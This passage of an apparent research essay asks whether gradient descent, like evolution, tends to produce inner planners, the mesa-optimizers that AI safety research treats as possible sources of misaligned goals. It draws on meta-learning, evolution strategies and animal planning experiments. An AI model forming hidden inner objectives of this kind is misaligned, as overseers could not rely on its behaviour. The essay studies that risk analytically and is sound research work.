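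Other researchers have compressed the learning rule itself. Several used Hebbian rules, which change a connection according to the activity of the neurons at its two ends. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (Palm, Najarro and Risi, 2020) trained a simulated four-legged walker whose neural connections started at random strengths and changed as it moved. With a separate rule for every connection, the walker traveled an average distance of 928. When many connections had to share rules, it barely moved, and changes to the training method raised the distance only to 555. Palm and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of finding good rules while also working out which connections should use them.

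Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided this problem by starting with one rule per connection and repeatedly merging similar ones. This reduced 12,288 rules to 384 and slightly improved performance on unfamiliar body shapes. But networks with fixed weights still did better on the familiar body, and those trained with noisy inputs were as robust on the unfamiliar ones. Together, the two results suggest that a compact learner can exist but be hard to find directly, and that extra parameters early in training may help.

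*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian et al., 2021) assigned plasticity rules to neurons instead of connections. The agent inherited 1,347 parameters, which governed 5,120 values that changed during its life. It had eight attempts at each randomly generated maze. In small mazes, a conventional recurrent network with more than 20,000 inherited parameters did slightly better than the agent. In larger mazes, the recurrent network started well but stopped improving after about three attempts. The agent started with no useful connections and eventually overtook it.

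The agent's advantage may have come from its larger memory as much as from its smaller genome. A recurrent network with N neurons has about N² weights but only N activations, so training can store far more in it than it can learn during an episode, whereas a human brain can hold more of what it learns than of what it inherits. Reducing the inherited parameters to about 700 or 800 also made performance much worse, though those versions had less memory too.

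*Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) reports the clearest benefit for general learning. Kirsch and Schmidhuber replaced each weight of a network with a tiny recurrent network, and all the tiny networks shared the same parameters. About 2,400 shared parameters controlled about 257,200 values that changed during learning. After training on handwritten digits, the system could learn to classify clothing, while an ordinary recurrent learner could not because it was too specialized to the digits. Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that other ways of discouraging overfitting might work as well.

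In all these systems except the recurrent and fixed networks used for comparison, the connections or their equivalents started at random, so the system had to learn during its lifetime to do anything useful. The results are therefore evidence about how general a learner becomes under a bottleneck, but much weaker evidence about whether a bottleneck produces a learner when a fixed network could do the task.

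### Whether training has a funnel of its own

One reply to the funnel argument is that training has other pressures toward compact solutions. Hubinger and colleagues list several. A network of limited size must get as much performance as possible from its parameters. Weight decay and shared weights restrict it further, and a transformer uses the same weights at every position in its context. Networks also tend to fit simple functions even without an explicit penalty. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a larger network can represent more algorithms, including more mesa-optimizers, so limited capacity can also make search less likely.

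A large language model's training data add another pressure, because they are much larger than the model. Patel calculated 0.07 bits per training token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and at that rate a model can store at most a small part of its training text word for word.

It is less clear that such a model lacks room for heuristics. The table compares its storage capacity with that of the human genome, assuming 16 bits per weight.

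| | Human genome | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that the outer process can set | At most 6 × 10⁹ | About 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Connections to specify | About 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bits available per connection | 0.00006 | 16 |

A network can't fully use the 16 bits in each weight, but even one usable bit per weight would give the model more than ten times the genome's capacity. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

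Training therefore compresses the data into the weights, whereas evolution also has to compress the wiring into the genome. Compressing data doesn't require a general procedure. Spelling rules, grammar and a table of capital cities all help to compress text, and a model can store an enormous number of them. So large models are short of capacity relative to their training text, but that shortage probably doesn't push them toward a general procedure, which is the effect that matters most for the funnel. Nobody knows how many heuristics it would take to replace a general search, so the shortage could have this effect on tasks that need an extremely large number. Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorized more fits the idea that extra capacity reduces the pressure to generalize.

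Learning doesn't require a funnel. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, trained ordinary transformers that became general in-context learners. Model size and the number of tasks affected whether a network memorized, generalized or failed to train. The learners' abilities depended more on how much memory they could access while learning than on how many parameters they had. Modern language models have a lot of this memory. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, about 440,000 tokens of context would take up as much storage as the weights, though much of that content would be redundant. Long contexts can therefore make in-context learning more powerful without adding pressure to compress what the weights store.

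### Growth in stages and innate rewards

A genome can also save space by controlling the order in which a brain develops, so that each stage builds on the last. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experimental parallel, a network trained to report whether the last N binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers first trained a small module for N = 2. Once it was more than 98% accurate, they added a copy with the same internal connections to handle N = 3, and so on up to N = 40. A separate small network generated the links between modules.

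Generating the links this way kept the number of trained parameters nearly constant as N grew, whereas training the links directly required more parameters for every new module. When the modules were small, the generated networks were also more robust to random changes in their links. The experiment shows that growing a network in stages can let a compact description specify a larger network. It doesn't show that training would discover the stages, because the researchers wrote the growth schedule themselves.

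Ordinary training has only a loose counterpart to this. Pretraining comes before fine-tuning, and a curriculum can move from short tasks to long ones, as with Shen and colleagues' web agents. But developers choose the sequence, and the network usually has all its connections from the start. It also has no control over which data it receives next during pretraining. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* describes most networks used to model perception as passive consumers of data, whereas a young animal's movements help determine its experience. Reinforcement learning is closer to development in this respect, because the agent's actions affect its later training data.

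Innate rewards let a genome guide learning without storing what the animal will learn. For example, a young animal that finds sweet tastes rewarding can learn where the local fruit trees are. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes distinguishes the part of the brain that learns and plans from the part that calculates rewards, and expects engineers to write their own version of the second. In reinforcement learning today, the reward usually comes from code outside the network. A network that learns within an episode can receive this reward as an input, as it did in Duan and colleagues' work. Without such an input, training would have to build both a way of judging outcomes and a procedure for improving them, and either one may do little to raise the score until the other works.

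## Selection of whole organisms and gradients for single weights

Natural selection scores an animal on its whole life, and the score doesn't show which genes contributed to it. Pretraining scores a network on every token it predicts, then calculates a separate correction for every weight. The two processes differ in the scored unit, which is the stretch of behavior that receives a single score, and in the update rule, which is how that score changes the system. People who argue about mesa-optimization often treat these as one difference.

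| Scored unit | Random variation and selection | Calculated adjustment to every weight |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Evolution strategies used for pretraining | Ordinary pretraining |
| One answer or episode | Evolution strategies used for reasoning | Reinforcement learning on outcomes |
| A life, or a series of episodes | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning across episodes, as in Duan and colleagues' work |

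Evolution strategies are a family of training methods that don't calculate gradients. In the version that researchers now use on language models, each step makes N copies of the network, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, scores the copies, and shifts the original toward the noise of the copies that did well:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations that copy's score is above the average, and α is the step size.

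Ordinary pretraining is less short-sighted than its place in the table suggests. A transformer reuses what it computed at earlier positions, so an error on a later token also changes how the network processes earlier text. Training can therefore reward a network for computing something it will need 50 tokens later. Unlike reinforcement learning, though, pretraining can't reward the network for choosing a word that leads to a useful result, because the text is fixed.

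### Credit for tokens and credit for weights

A long answer raises the problem of credit assignment twice, because training has to find out which tokens led to success and which weights produced those tokens. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method of training language models on outcomes, handles the two very differently. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, a checker gives each a reward r, and answer i receives the score

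Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. As Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, explain, GRPO applies the same score to every token in an answer. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in those two gets 1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients, then works out how each weight affected the probability of each token. GRPO therefore has precise information about the weights and very little about the tokens.

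Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so it responds only loosely to the effect of a single gene. If an animal with a useful new gene dies young of an infection, the gene may disappear with it. The gene's average effect matters only over many animals, and sexual reproduction helps by putting the gene in many combinations with other genes. A brain could even grow as a by-product of selection on another trait.

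### Does a lifetime of use favor general abilities?

Some skeptics conclude that gradient descent is less likely than evolution to produce mesa-optimizers. A neuron that fires once every six or seven seconds fires about 240 million times in 50 years, so a mutation that changes how neurons work has to help, on balance, across a very wide range of situations. Gradient descent calculates which changes would help on single examples and averages them. On this view, evolution favors general abilities such as planning much more strongly, while gradient descent can produce a collection of special cases.

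Averaging has a larger effect than this argument implies. Suppose a change lowers the loss on one example by 1 and raises it by 0.01 on each of the other 999 in a batch. The average loss rises by about 0.009, so gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction. Momentum, which adds a fading share of earlier updates to each new one, extends the averaging over many batches.

However, averaging doesn't remove a change that helps one example and leaves the others alone. That change lowers the average loss by 0.001, so gradient descent will make it. Natural selection might not preserve a mutation with a similarly small benefit, because chance largely decides the fate of a mutation whose advantage is much smaller than one divided by the population size. In a population of 100, an advantage of 0.001 would have little effect on whether the mutation spreads.

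This seems to me the strongest version of the skeptics' argument, because it means gradient descent can accumulate many narrow improvements that selection would lose. But the same noise also hides small general improvements, and a planner may have to develop through such improvements.

Another reply is that gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so it might build algorithms whose parts are useless separately. But it calculates each weight's adjustment as if the others were fixed. Suppose an ability depends on the product of two weights, with loss (1 − w₁w₂)². If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero and neither weight moves. If both start at 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, each grows by about a fifth per update at first. Networks start from random weights, so exact zeros are rare. But if the ability depends on the product of ten weights, all at 0.1, the gradient for each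 is about a hundred million times smaller than with two.

Moving many weights together helps with pairs of parts much more than with long chains, and the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe remains. Evolution can partly avoid this problem, because a mutation with no effect can spread by chance and become useful when a later mutation appears.

The skeptics' argument is weakest for models trained on outcomes, because a change to the weights has to help over a whole reasoning trace rather than on one token. A trace may use the same weights tens of thousands of times, though this is still far fewer than 240 million. Pretrained models can also imitate people who plan, so training on outcomes may only need to strengthen planning that is already there.

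### How much a gradient saves

A step straight down the slope has an alignment of 1 with the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and a step at right angles to it has an alignment of 0. In d dimensions, the average alignment of a random step, ignoring its sign, is about

√(2/(πd))

In a network with a billion weights, a random step that lowers the loss makes on average about 0.000025 times as much progress as a gradient step of the same length. Training that keeps only such steps therefore needs about 40,000 of them to match one gradient step, and it has to try about 80,000, since roughly half raise the loss. The kept steps also move the network about 200 step lengths in directions perpendicular to the gradient. Calculating a gradient and updating the weights takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once.

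Evolution strategies can fine-tune large language models, even though the numbers above suggest they should fail. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 copies per step. They tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth as many training examples as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

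One reason is that training on outcomes doesn't provide an exact gradient. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from answers in which the model sampled every token, and the estimate gets noisier as answers get longer. Qiu and colleagues' method instead adds noise to the weights once for each copy of the model, and each copy then answers without further randomness. They cite an analysis by Vemula and colleagues in which the difficulty of exploring through actions grows with the fourth power of the time before the reward, while that of exploring through weights grows with the square of the number of weights.

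The other reason is that most directions hardly affect the task. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculate how far evolution strategies would move the weights if the score had no influence at all. After T steps, the expected squared distance is

α²Td/N

With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), the distance works out to about 87. They measured 87.28 after training on Countdown, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. Almost all of the movement was therefore a random walk, and the small part that followed the slope was enough to learn the task.

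Evolution strategies look much less efficient when a network starts from random weights and learns to predict text. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues trained a small character-level model this way, with up to 262,144 copies per step, each reading 100 characters. It reached a loss of 3.41 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uniform guessing. An eightfold increase in the number of copies lowered the loss by 0.4 bits. Qiu and colleagues used almost 9,000 times fewer copies, but they tested each one on many more samples and started from models that gradient descent had already trained.

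The advantage of gradients thus seems to depend on how much of the output each score covers. It is largest when every token has its own score, and it can shrink or disappear when a whole answer gets a single score.

### When evolution follows the gradient

Evolution can be inefficient and still move in the same direction as gradient descent on average. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove this for a simple case. They start with one network and repeatedly add a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. If the loss U falls, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔU, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. For very small mutations, the weights x follow

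dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U(x) + random noise

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise.

To see why, suppose there is a single weight, the slope is 1, β is 10, and each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01. Downhill moves always survive and uphill moves survive about 90% of the time, so the average move is about 0.0005 downhill. Simulations of shallow and deep networks showed that the match can also hold for mutations of finite size.

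The proof shows that the average of many runs follows the gradient. In any single run with a billion weights, the noise is far larger than the movement along the gradient. Whitelam and colleagues also exclude methods in which networks in a population exchange information or mutations change a network's structure.

*Genes did misalignment first*, an essay by an evolutionary biologist, credits Oly Sourbut with a set of conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. Sourbut acknowledges that none of these conditions fully holds in real evolution.

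| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Fitness depends only on the genome, in a fixed way | Arms races, and traits whose value depends on how common they are |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA's separate letters, and duplicated genes |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Biased mutation |
| Mutations are extremely small | Single mutations with large effects |
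| One parent has two offspring, and one survives | Competition among many variants at once |
| Organisms do not mix their genes | Sexual recombination |

A second version of the argument replaces the last two conditions with a large population whose genes mix completely. This allows recombination but still excludes separate species. Even then, the effective learning rate can vary with the slope, whereas it is constant in the simplest form of gradient descent.

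Some of the exclusions could affect whether planning evolves. A large mutation can cross a dip in fitness that small steps can't, and recombination can bring together parts that arose in different animals. Arms races keep creating new problems as rivals adapt. Sourbut compares them to self-play, in which a network trains against versions of itself, so some networks also face new problems as their opponents adapt.

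Other work finds more general similarities. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, present another equivalence that holds in a limiting case. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both processes to

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where f is the slope of performance, M rescales the movement, b includes effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Bayesian updating and Newton's method fit the same formula, so sharing it is weak evidence that two processes will find similar solutions.

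Whitelam and colleagues' proof compares update rules and assumes that the scored unit is the same for both. U can be any loss, whether it covers one token or a whole life, so the proof does not settle the argument about a lifetime of use.

### The same network trained both ways

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, varied both the update rule and the unit being scored. They trained a network to balance a pole on a moving platform, once by gradient descent and once by a genetic algorithm, which copied the best networks with random changes. Both trained networks kept the pole up for the maximum of 1,000 time steps. The two networks chose the same direction to push significantly more often than chance, though the distributions of their responses differed. On another task, learning the attributes of plants and animals,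 networks trained by either method learned broad categories before narrow ones.

Midler and Pan Vazquez then had the genetic algorithm score each network on its performance after brief training by gradient descent. Its offspring inherited the weights from before that training, much as animals don't inherit what their parents learned. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network balanced the pole for about five steps, no better than an untrained one. On the plants and animals task, evolved networks also performed badly at first, but the number of training passes they needed to learn it fell from 1,597 to 148 over 4,000 generations.

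In these experiments, changing the scored unit mattered much more than changing the update rule. With the new unit, the process produced fast learners instead of good performers. But gradient descent was the learning rule throughout, and each network faced the same task in every generation, so the results don't show evolution producing a general learner.

*Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks (2025)* also reports that the two update rules generally perform comparably in simulated networks of chemicals that bind in pairs.

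Networks that perform similarly can differ greatly in their internal representations. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Each network drew one image by computing each pixel's color from its position. They took an evolved network that drew a skull and used gradient descent to train another with the same architecture to draw the same picture. The evolved network represented the skull's symmetry in its early layers, and changing a single weight could adjust the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network did not represent the two sides as symmetric until its final layer, and changing its weights produced meaningless distortions.

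Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and built on simpler images, while the network trained by gradient descent had to copy a finished one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that evolution favors reusable procedures and gradient descent favors patchworks. Kumar and colleagues think pursuing a single fixed objective may cause the patchworks, and they expect evolutionary algorithms that pursue one to produce similar results.

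Language models allow a closer comparison, because both methods can start from the same model and use the same reward. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated part of Qiu and colleagues' work and got a different ranking. The table shows percent accuracy on Countdown.

| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
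| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Hoy and colleagues | 75.1 | 74.5 |

On the Llama model, the two teams got similar results from evolution strategies but very different ones from GRPO, so much of their disagreement may come from how they set up GRPO.

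Hoy and colleagues also compared the trained weights. The two methods moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, but models on the straight line between the two solutions performed about as well as the solutions themselves. This fits the idea that both methods found much the same solution and that evolution strategies added a large random component. That component may be harmful. After models were trained on four tasks in sequence, their accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found similar forgetting, which Ba and colleagues attribute to overfitting on small training sets.

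The methods also differed in how many problems a model could solve with repeated attempts. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, GRPO improved average first-attempt accuracy more than evolution strategies did. But in 15 of 18 comparisons after training on simple math problems, GRPO left the model less likely than the original to find a correct answer within 16 or 32 attempts. Evolution strategies improved the average success rate at 1, 16 and 32 attempts. A wider range of answers gives a search process more options, but it isn't evidence that the network searches.

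All of these language models had already been pretrained with gradient descent. The comparisons show that two update rules can adjust existing abilities in similar ways, but not whether both would have created those abilities.

### Whether granularity changes the odds of a planner

How many steps are scored together probably matters more than whether selection acts on whole organisms or gradients adjust single weights. Training can reward an early step for making a later one possible only if some score reflects both. Pretraining does this for computations within the network but not for actions, while training on outcomes does it for both. Scoring more steps together makes planning more useful but doesn't require it, because a fixed routine can also earn a good final score.

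The update rule could make mesa-optimization more or less likely. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, a more efficient base optimizer has a larger budget, P, for search and tuning. With f(x) = x², as in the earlier example, and N = 100 tasks, the best division of P is as follows.

| P | Bits of search | Bits of tuning per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 75 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 9,975 |

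Greater efficiency first allows a more powerful search, then makes search a small part of what the network does. Evolution may have favored flexible brains partly because it was so bad at tuning each response separately. Gradient descent is much better at this, so a general planner is less likely when there are few enough tasks to tune for each one. With enough different tasks, search regains its advantage. In this example, even a budget of 1,000,000 bits would all go to search once N reached 2,000.

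## When planning beats habit in animals

An animal can learn quickly and still act only from habit, repeating actions that were rewarded before without working out what they will lead to now. In Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), Malcolm MacIver, who studies the evolution of planning at Northwestern University, gives the example of people who keep typing an old password for a while after changing it. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a habit is quick because the brain only looks up a stored value for each action, but if conditions change, that value stays wrong until new experience corrects it. A planner calculates values from a model of its surroundings, so it can adjust at once, though the calculation takes more work.

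The rule q − c > p can't determine whether an animal should plan or rely on habit, because it compares learning with a fixed response, and both habits and plans can use what the animal has learned.

### Prey that plan and prey that don't

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compared habit and planning in a simulated chase. A prey animal on a 15-by-15 grid had to reach a refuge 14 moves away before a predator caught it. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It pursued the prey 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

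The planning prey used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many imagined sequences of possible moves and countermoves. It planned anew before every move, imagining up to 5,000 states each time. The habitual prey had a stock of complete routes that had kept a planner alive. It picked one, favoring routes that had worked well, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

In an open world without obstacles, the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Imagining more states helped very little at the shortest range and much more at longer ones, but survival never exceeded about 10%. Habitual prey did about as well as the best planner at every range, and most successful routes followed the walls. There may have been a small gap between habit and planning, since the difference was close to statistical significance at four of the five ranges before correction for multiple comparisons.

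Longer vision made planning more useful for finding good routes, but once a planner had found them, the prey could follow them by habit. A base optimizer can likewise search during training and store the results in the network as heuristics.

In the second experiment, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. Mugan and MacIver generated 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter, which they measured as entropy:

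H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the fraction of cells that contain an obstacle. The table converts entropy back into that fraction.

| Entropy | Cells blocked | Routes that led to survival | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 5% | Few, mostly along the walls | No significant difference |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 to 15% | Many, depending on the predator's moves | Planning clearly better |
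| 0.7 to 0.9 | 19 to 32% | Very few, because obstacles closed off the rest | No significant difference |

Prey that planned survived most often when clutter was moderate, though still in less than about 45% of chases on average. At that level of clutter, prey could use obstacles to hide, or to lure the predator to one side and escape around the other. Which tactic worked depended on where the predator was, so a memorized route could lead the prey straight to the predator. The advantage of planning also depended on seeing far. In the layouts with the most varied escape routes, planners that could see at most five cells ahead did no better than habitual prey with unlimited vision, because the planners often didn't know where the predator was.

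Even in moderately cluttered environments, the prey didn't need to plan all the time. In *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments*, Mugan and MacIver (2019) tested a prey that followed a habitual route through poorly connected areas and started planning when it was about to enter a well-connected one, where it could go in many directions. It acted from habit 75% to 85% of the time, and its survival rate was only 9% lower than that of a prey that always planned.

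### Assumptions that favor planning

The simulated prey had a perfect map of its surroundings and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. Planning also carried no penalty, because the predator waited while the prey simulated 5,000 states. A real animal would lose time and energy by planning.

In their supplement, Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that no brain is likely to plan this way. With four possible moves at each step, looking six steps ahead means considering 4,096 sequences (4⁶), and looking 14 steps ahead to the refuge would mean considering about 268 million. They regard their planner as an upper bound that animals might approach more efficiently, for example by planning a series of subgoals. A follow-up, *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022), found the original planner too slow to run in real time. The replacement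 planner directs its search toward places where the layout is likely to offer opportunities, and it matched the survival rates of real animals with much less computation.

Mugan and MacIver gave the habitual prey routes copied from the planner so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge. This helped the habitual prey, which never had to discover the routes by trial and error in a task where one error can be fatal. But its behavior was so rigid that it couldn't turn away from a predator in plain view.

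This rigidity is the main obstacle to applying the result to networks. The grid has 225 cells, so there are at most 225 × 225 = 50,625 combinations of prey and predator positions. For any one layout, a table with an entry for each combination could store the best move whenever the two can see each other. Gradient descent could probably compress that table into a much smaller set of reactions. The resulting network would respond flexibly to the predator without planning, and the simulation doesn't show that a planner would beat it.

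The habitual prey also had a separate stock of routes for each layout, so the variety that made planning worthwhile came from the predator's movements within a familiar place. Task diversity in machine learning is more like a constant supply of new layouts, and the experiment did not test habit in new layouts. Planning with an accurate map would probably have a larger advantage under those conditions, since routes memorized in one layout often run into obstacles in another.

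### Three conditions for planning

These results suggest that animals in general benefit from planning when good responses differ from case to case, they can foresee the consequences of their actions, and they have time to act on what they foresee.

In open and densely cluttered layouts, a few routes were enough for the simulated prey, so planning had little advantage over habit. Restricting the prey's vision also reduced the advantage by making its predictions less accurate. Accuracy matters because errors accumulate over a long plan. Suppose a habit succeeds in 40% of cases, while a six-step plan succeeds only if the animal predicts every step correctly. With 95% accuracy per step, the plan succeeds about 74% of the time. With 80% accuracy, it succeeds only about 26% of the time, and the habit is better. Planning again after every move, as the simulated prey did, reduces this problem.

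Mugan and MacIver connect planning with life on land because animals can see roughly 100 times farther through air than through water. A fish often has about a second to respond to a predator, while the same animal on land would have at least 100 times as long. In an earlier version of the study, *How sensory ecology affects the utility of planning* (2018), they note that the extra time permits an animal to consider several futures but doesn't require it to.

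Each part has a counterpart in training, and a set of tasks can be very varied and still lack any of them.

| Condition for an animal | Corresponding property of a training task | Varied tasks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses differ from case to case | The best action depends on details of the case that a manageable set of stored rules can't cover | Thousands of mazes in which a light always marks the way to the exit |
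| The animal can foresee consequences | The network can learn, or read from its input, how actions change the situation | Slot machines with new, unknown odds in every episode |
| It has time to act on them | The network can do enough computation before it commits to an action, and training rewards early actions for later results | Chess positions that a network with very few layers must answer in one forward pass |

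The slot machines favor learning because their odds stay the same within an episode, but a planner has little information to use until it has learned those odds. This kind of variety can therefore produce a good learner that doesn't plan.

Most animals may manage without planning even when it would help. In *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013) suggest that innate rules and simple learning often work nearly as well as planning. They expect planning mainly where an animal's destinations change unpredictably and travel takes a lot of energy, and only in species that can sustain the brain it requires.

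Habitat alone does not easily explain why some animals plan and reptiles apparently don't. Many reptiles have good vision and live in the same landscapes as mammals and birds, but there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver consider three explanations. Researchers may not have looked hard enough, reptiles may be too low to the ground to see over grass and shrubs, or planning may require more computation than a small, cold brain can perform. They lean toward the last. Warm-blooded animals have brains 10 to 40 times as large relative to body size, and warmth makes neurons faster. If this is right, planning can be useful in an environment for hundreds of millions of years without evolving there.

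### Apes, ravens and jays

The best-known evidence for planning in animals comes from experiments in which they choose an object they can use only later. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes two of these experiments in detail.

In Mulcahy and Call's *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), orangutans and bonobos first learned to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. The researchers then blocked the apparatus and offered each ape the right tool along with three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room and could return only after one hour in a test of 16 trials, or after 14 hours in a test of 12. The apes chose the right tool more often than the 25% expected by chance.

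Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens a similar test in 2017. The birds learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They later chose the useful object over three useless ones, even though they had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours to use it. In another test they could also choose a small piece of food to eat immediately, but they usually preferred the tool or the cap.

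Jays hide food for later, which gives researchers a more natural behavior to study. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that scrub jays preferred to store food where they had learned to expect none the next morning. Canada jays showed no such preference. In tests of whether animals can prepare for a need they don't yet feel, scrub jays, Eurasian jays and squirrel monkeys succeeded, while rats and rhesus macaques seemed to fail. But critics dispute whether the successes required foresight, and some results have not replicated.

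Observations of wild animals avoid the effects of training. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler recorded 1,169 loud calls by 15 male orangutans in Sumatra and compared the direction each male faced while calling with the direction he later traveled. Unrelated directions would differ by 90 degrees on average. After a male's first spontaneous call of the day, the median difference was 45 degrees an hour later and 62 degrees six hours later. Calls made near the nest in the evening still predicted a male's direction the next afternoon. One dominant male made 60% of the calls. The results suggest that the males had a destination in mind for many hours, but don't show whether they compared several destinations before choosing one.

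### The explanation by associative learning

Lind argues that the ape and raven experiments don't require planning at all. In his model, an animal stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of doing something in response to a stimulus, such as taking a bottle cap. The other, w, is the value of encountering the stimulus itself. After each action, both values move toward the value of whatever comes next:

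v ← v + α(u′ + w′ − v)

w ← w + α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. Food has inborn value, but a bottle cap doesn't. When a raven first gives the cap to a person and receives food, the sight of the person gains value. The next time the raven takes a cap and then meets the person, taking the cap gains value too. So value spreads backward from the food, one step per trial.

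A simplified calculation with Lind's settings shows how large this effect can be. Suppose α is 0.2, the food is worth 6, every action starts with a value v of 1, and the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^v. If all 35 of the ravens' training trials with the cap succeeded, the value of taking it would rise to 5.98. Lind assumes that the birds also handled each useless object five times without reward, which would lower the value of taking one to 0.33. The raven would then choose the cap over three useless objects 99% of the time. If it could also take a piece of food worth 2, it would still choose the cap 97% of the time, which looks like self-control.

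The delay makes almost no difference in this model, because the stored values don't fade overnight. The calculation may also explain why the apes did worse than the ravens. An ape with the minimum five training trials on a hook, and no earlier experience with the useless objects, would at first choose the hook about 45% of the time.

Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment, using the same learning settings throughout, and reproduced the main patterns in both. A simpler model without w failed because taking the object never led directly to food.

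The fit was worst in a test that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out this kind of explanation. New apes received food for bringing back the right tool, without having to use it. If the tool had become attractive by association with food, they should have kept choosing it, but they returned with it in only 2 of 16 trials. Lind answers that a higher penalty for carrying the tool would narrow the gap. He also finds the result hard to interpret, because the connection between tool and food was less clear and two of the four apes never attempted the problem. These points are fair, but adjusting the penalty afterward makes the explanation less convincing for this test.

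When an associative model fits an animal's behavior well, that shows only that associations could have produced the behavior. Researchers who believe that animals plan have accepted some of this criticism. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can save an object to trade for food later, but grants that heavy training may have made the object attractive in itself. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, lists planning in ravens among the abilities still in dispute, though it argues that association can't explain everything birds do. For example, chicks can find their way around a barrier even if they have never encountered one before.

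Part of the dispute is about what counts as planning. Osvath and Kabadayi replied to their critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind's simulated ravens meet that definition, although, as Lind says, they can't imagine different outcomes. Under Godfrey-Smith's stricter definition, the ravens have only habits.

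Lind also cites as evidence that associative learning programs have beaten people at chess and Go. This example is weaker than it looks because AlphaZero, which mastered both games, combined learned position values with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Mugan and MacIver gave their planning prey.

Better evidence for planning comes from tasks in which stored values can't supply the answer. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (Osvath and Johansson, 2024) describes rats that pause at a fork in a maze and look in each direction. While a rat hesitates, neurons that normally fire in particular places represent the different routes ahead. This is consistent with the rat comparing routes, though it doesn't prove that the comparison determines its choice. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues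 (2026) tested mice in complex mazes with a random start and goal on every trial, so a habit of following one route would be of little use. They also designed the test to distinguish route planning from simply heading toward the goal.

### How many times planning evolved

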